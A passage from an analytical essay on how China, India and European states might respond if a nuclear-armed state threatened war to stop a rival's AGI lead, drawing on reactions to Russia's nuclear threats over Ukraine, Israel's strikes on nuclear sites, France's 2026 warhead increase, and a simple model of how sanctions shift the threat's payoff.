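In early March 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 141 to 5 to condemn both Russia's invasion of Ukraine and Putin's nuclear alert. China and India were among the 35 countries that abstained.

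India and China both became more critical of Russia in the autumn of 2022, when Russian troops were retreating and American officials feared that Putin might use a nuclear weapon. In September Narendra Modi told Putin in public that this was not an era of war. In October India's defence minister told his Russian counterpart that neither side should resort to nuclear weapons. Xi Jinping called on the world to oppose the use of nuclear weapons, or threats to use them, when he met the German chancellor on 4 November. Two weeks later in Bali, the G20, a group of large economies that includes Russia, declared that the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons was "inadmissible". It repeated the phrase in New Delhi in 2023.

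American officials think the Chinese and Indian warnings against using nuclear weapons had some effect. William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in December 2022 that Xi's and Modi's concerns were having an impact on the Russians. In January 2025 Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, said there was reason to believe that China had told Moscow not to use nuclear weapons. But the United States had also warned Russia of catastrophic consequences, and the Russian army escaped from Kherson without the collapse that might have tempted Putin to use them. He denied ever planning to. Nobody outside the Kremlin can say how much the Chinese and Indian warnings mattered.

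Objections from China and India didn't stop Russia's nuclear threats. In March 2023 Xi and Putin jointly said that nuclear powers should not station nuclear weapons abroad, and four days later Putin announced that he would put some in Belarus. Neither China nor India punished Russia for it. India bought about 2 per cent of its imported oil from Russia before the war and more than a third by 2023. The two governments seem to have objected seriously to nuclear use but only verbally to nuclear threats. A lagging state could expect similar treatment if it threatened war over AI without preparing to start one.

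### Why the threatener would look like the aggressor

Russia could at least say that it was threatening countries that were arming its enemy, but a threat over AGI would be directed at research, much of it commercial. Companies worldwide use American models, and factories in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands supply the chips or the chipmaking machines. France, Britain, India and the Gulf states have AI projects of their own. Their governments would have to wonder which technology the next ultimatum would forbid, and whether it would cover their own data centres.

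Israel's attack on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 shows how governments can react to force used against a future danger. Israel said its survival was at stake. The Security Council condemned the attack unanimously, with American support, although the only penalty the United States imposed was to delay some deliveries of fighter aircraft. When Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, affirmed its right to defend itself, while China and Russia condemned the attack. The legal question was much the same in both cases, but Israel's friends viewed the targets differently, roughly as one would expect from Schwartz's experiments.

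Some governments would have reasons to sympathise with the lagging state. Pimpale argues that a country able to disarm its rivals could credibly threaten to win almost any war, and would have enormous leverage even if it never fired. India and Pakistan, whose arsenals are smaller, would lose their deterrents along with Russia and China. Countries without nuclear weapons would also face a United States that nobody could resist. Other governments may worry more about whether anyone can control AGI than about who does.

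But a government can share these fears and still oppose the threat. India wouldn't want Russia to decide by ultimatum what other countries may build, and a nuclear war over AI would kill Indians too. The more natural response would be to support the aim but reject the method, for example by calling for a treaty. Perry World House sees more momentum for agreements on the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons than for traditional arms control. Pimpale is less hopeful, because a leading state has no reason to sign a treaty that would benefit only the laggards. Third countries could give it a reason by requiring its signature for access to their markets or chip-making equipment. A lagging state that first sought a treaty this way would find more supporters than one that began with a threat.

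China's reaction to a Russian threat would matter most. If Russia demanded that only the United States stop, China would benefit, so Beijing could condemn the threat in public and do nothing to end it. If Russia demanded that everyone stop, China would also be a target, and Russia depends too heavily on trade with China to ignore Beijing's objections.

### How Europe is already responding to nuclear danger

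America's allies would probably respond by strengthening their defences, as France has begun to do. On 2 March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced the first increase in France's nuclear warheads since 1992. *France to Increase Nuclear Force and European Nuclear Cooperation* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that France will also stop publishing the size of its arsenal. CSIS's *Macron’s Île-Longue Speech* links the increase to the war in Ukraine and to shifting American priorities. Reuters (2026) adds that Donald Trump's rapprochement with Russia had unsettled European governments.

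French nuclear-armed aircraft could deploy temporarily to allied countries under a policy Macron calls forward deterrence. The Parliament Magazine's *The EU welcomes France’s nuclear turn, but questions remain* says France will deepen nuclear cooperation with seven European states, including Germany and Poland. These partners can join the planning and contribute conventional forces in support, but only France can decide to use nuclear weapons, according to bne IntelliNews' *Macron offers temporary nuclear deployments as Europe hardens deterrence stance*.

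Chatham House's *Macron's nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) explains that France also wants to prevent proliferation. A country that trusts French protection has less reason to build its own bomb. Poland may still doubt that a French president would risk an attack on Paris to defend Warsaw, just as Europeans have long doubted that an American president would risk one on New York to defend them.

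A threat over AGI could strengthen these alliances or strain them. Germans and Poles might rally behind Washington against another act of nuclear blackmail. They might also ask why they should risk destruction so that American companies can keep their lead, especially if they already distrust the American government. A clever lagging state would encourage the second reaction by offering to spare any country that pressed Washington to stop.

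### Whether the responses would arrive in time

Governments can condemn a threat and freeze assets within days, but they take years to change the military balance. The table shows how quickly they acted after Russia invaded Ukraine. They were responding mainly to the invasion, so they might move more slowly against a state that had only made a threat.

| Response | Time after the invasion |
|---|---|
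| Western governments freeze Russian central bank reserves | 4 days |
| UN General Assembly condemns the invasion and the nuclear alert | 6 days |
| EU ban on most Russian crude oil takes effect | 9 months |
| Finland joins NATO | 13 months |
| France orders more warheads | 4 years |

New nuclear programmes would be slow too. A member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty has to give three months' notice before leaving. South Korea, where polls regularly find that about 70 per cent of people want a national bomb, would then need many more months to build a first device and longer to build a force that could survive an attack. The prospect of more nuclear-armed neighbours might worry Beijing, but it would matter much less if Beijing expected to lose its own deterrent within two years. If AGI could neutralise Russia's thousands of warheads, a handful of South Korean ones would be of little use.

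Restrictions on technology would take effect sooner and hurt China most. China can't buy the machines needed to make the most advanced chips, which only the Dutch company ASML produces, but it still buys older ones. The Netherlands and Japan could stop selling and repairing chipmaking equipment soon after a threat, which would put China further behind in AI. China also exports more than $3 trillion of goods a year, so it has far more trade to lose than Russia, which is already under heavy Western sanctions. Russia's economy still grew in 2023 and 2024 despite those sanctions.

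Even a moderate penalty could change the decision of a state that was unsure whether it would be disarmed. In the earlier worked example, threatening nuclear war made sense if the chance of being disarmed was above 25 per cent. Suppose other countries' reactions impose a loss of 5 on the lagging state whatever happens, a twentieth of what it would lose in a war. The threshold then doubles to 50 per cent. Such a small penalty matters because the threat had only one chance in five of working, so its expected benefit was already small.

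The same penalty wouldn't stop a government that put the chance at 60 per cent, since the threat would still leave it better off by 2. Other states therefore have the most influence early, while the lagging state's leaders still doubt the forecast. Once those leaders are convinced they are about to lose their deterrent, they will see sanctions as the smaller loss. At that point China or India might do more good by helping to negotiate limits on AI-enabled weapons than by promising to punish a threat.
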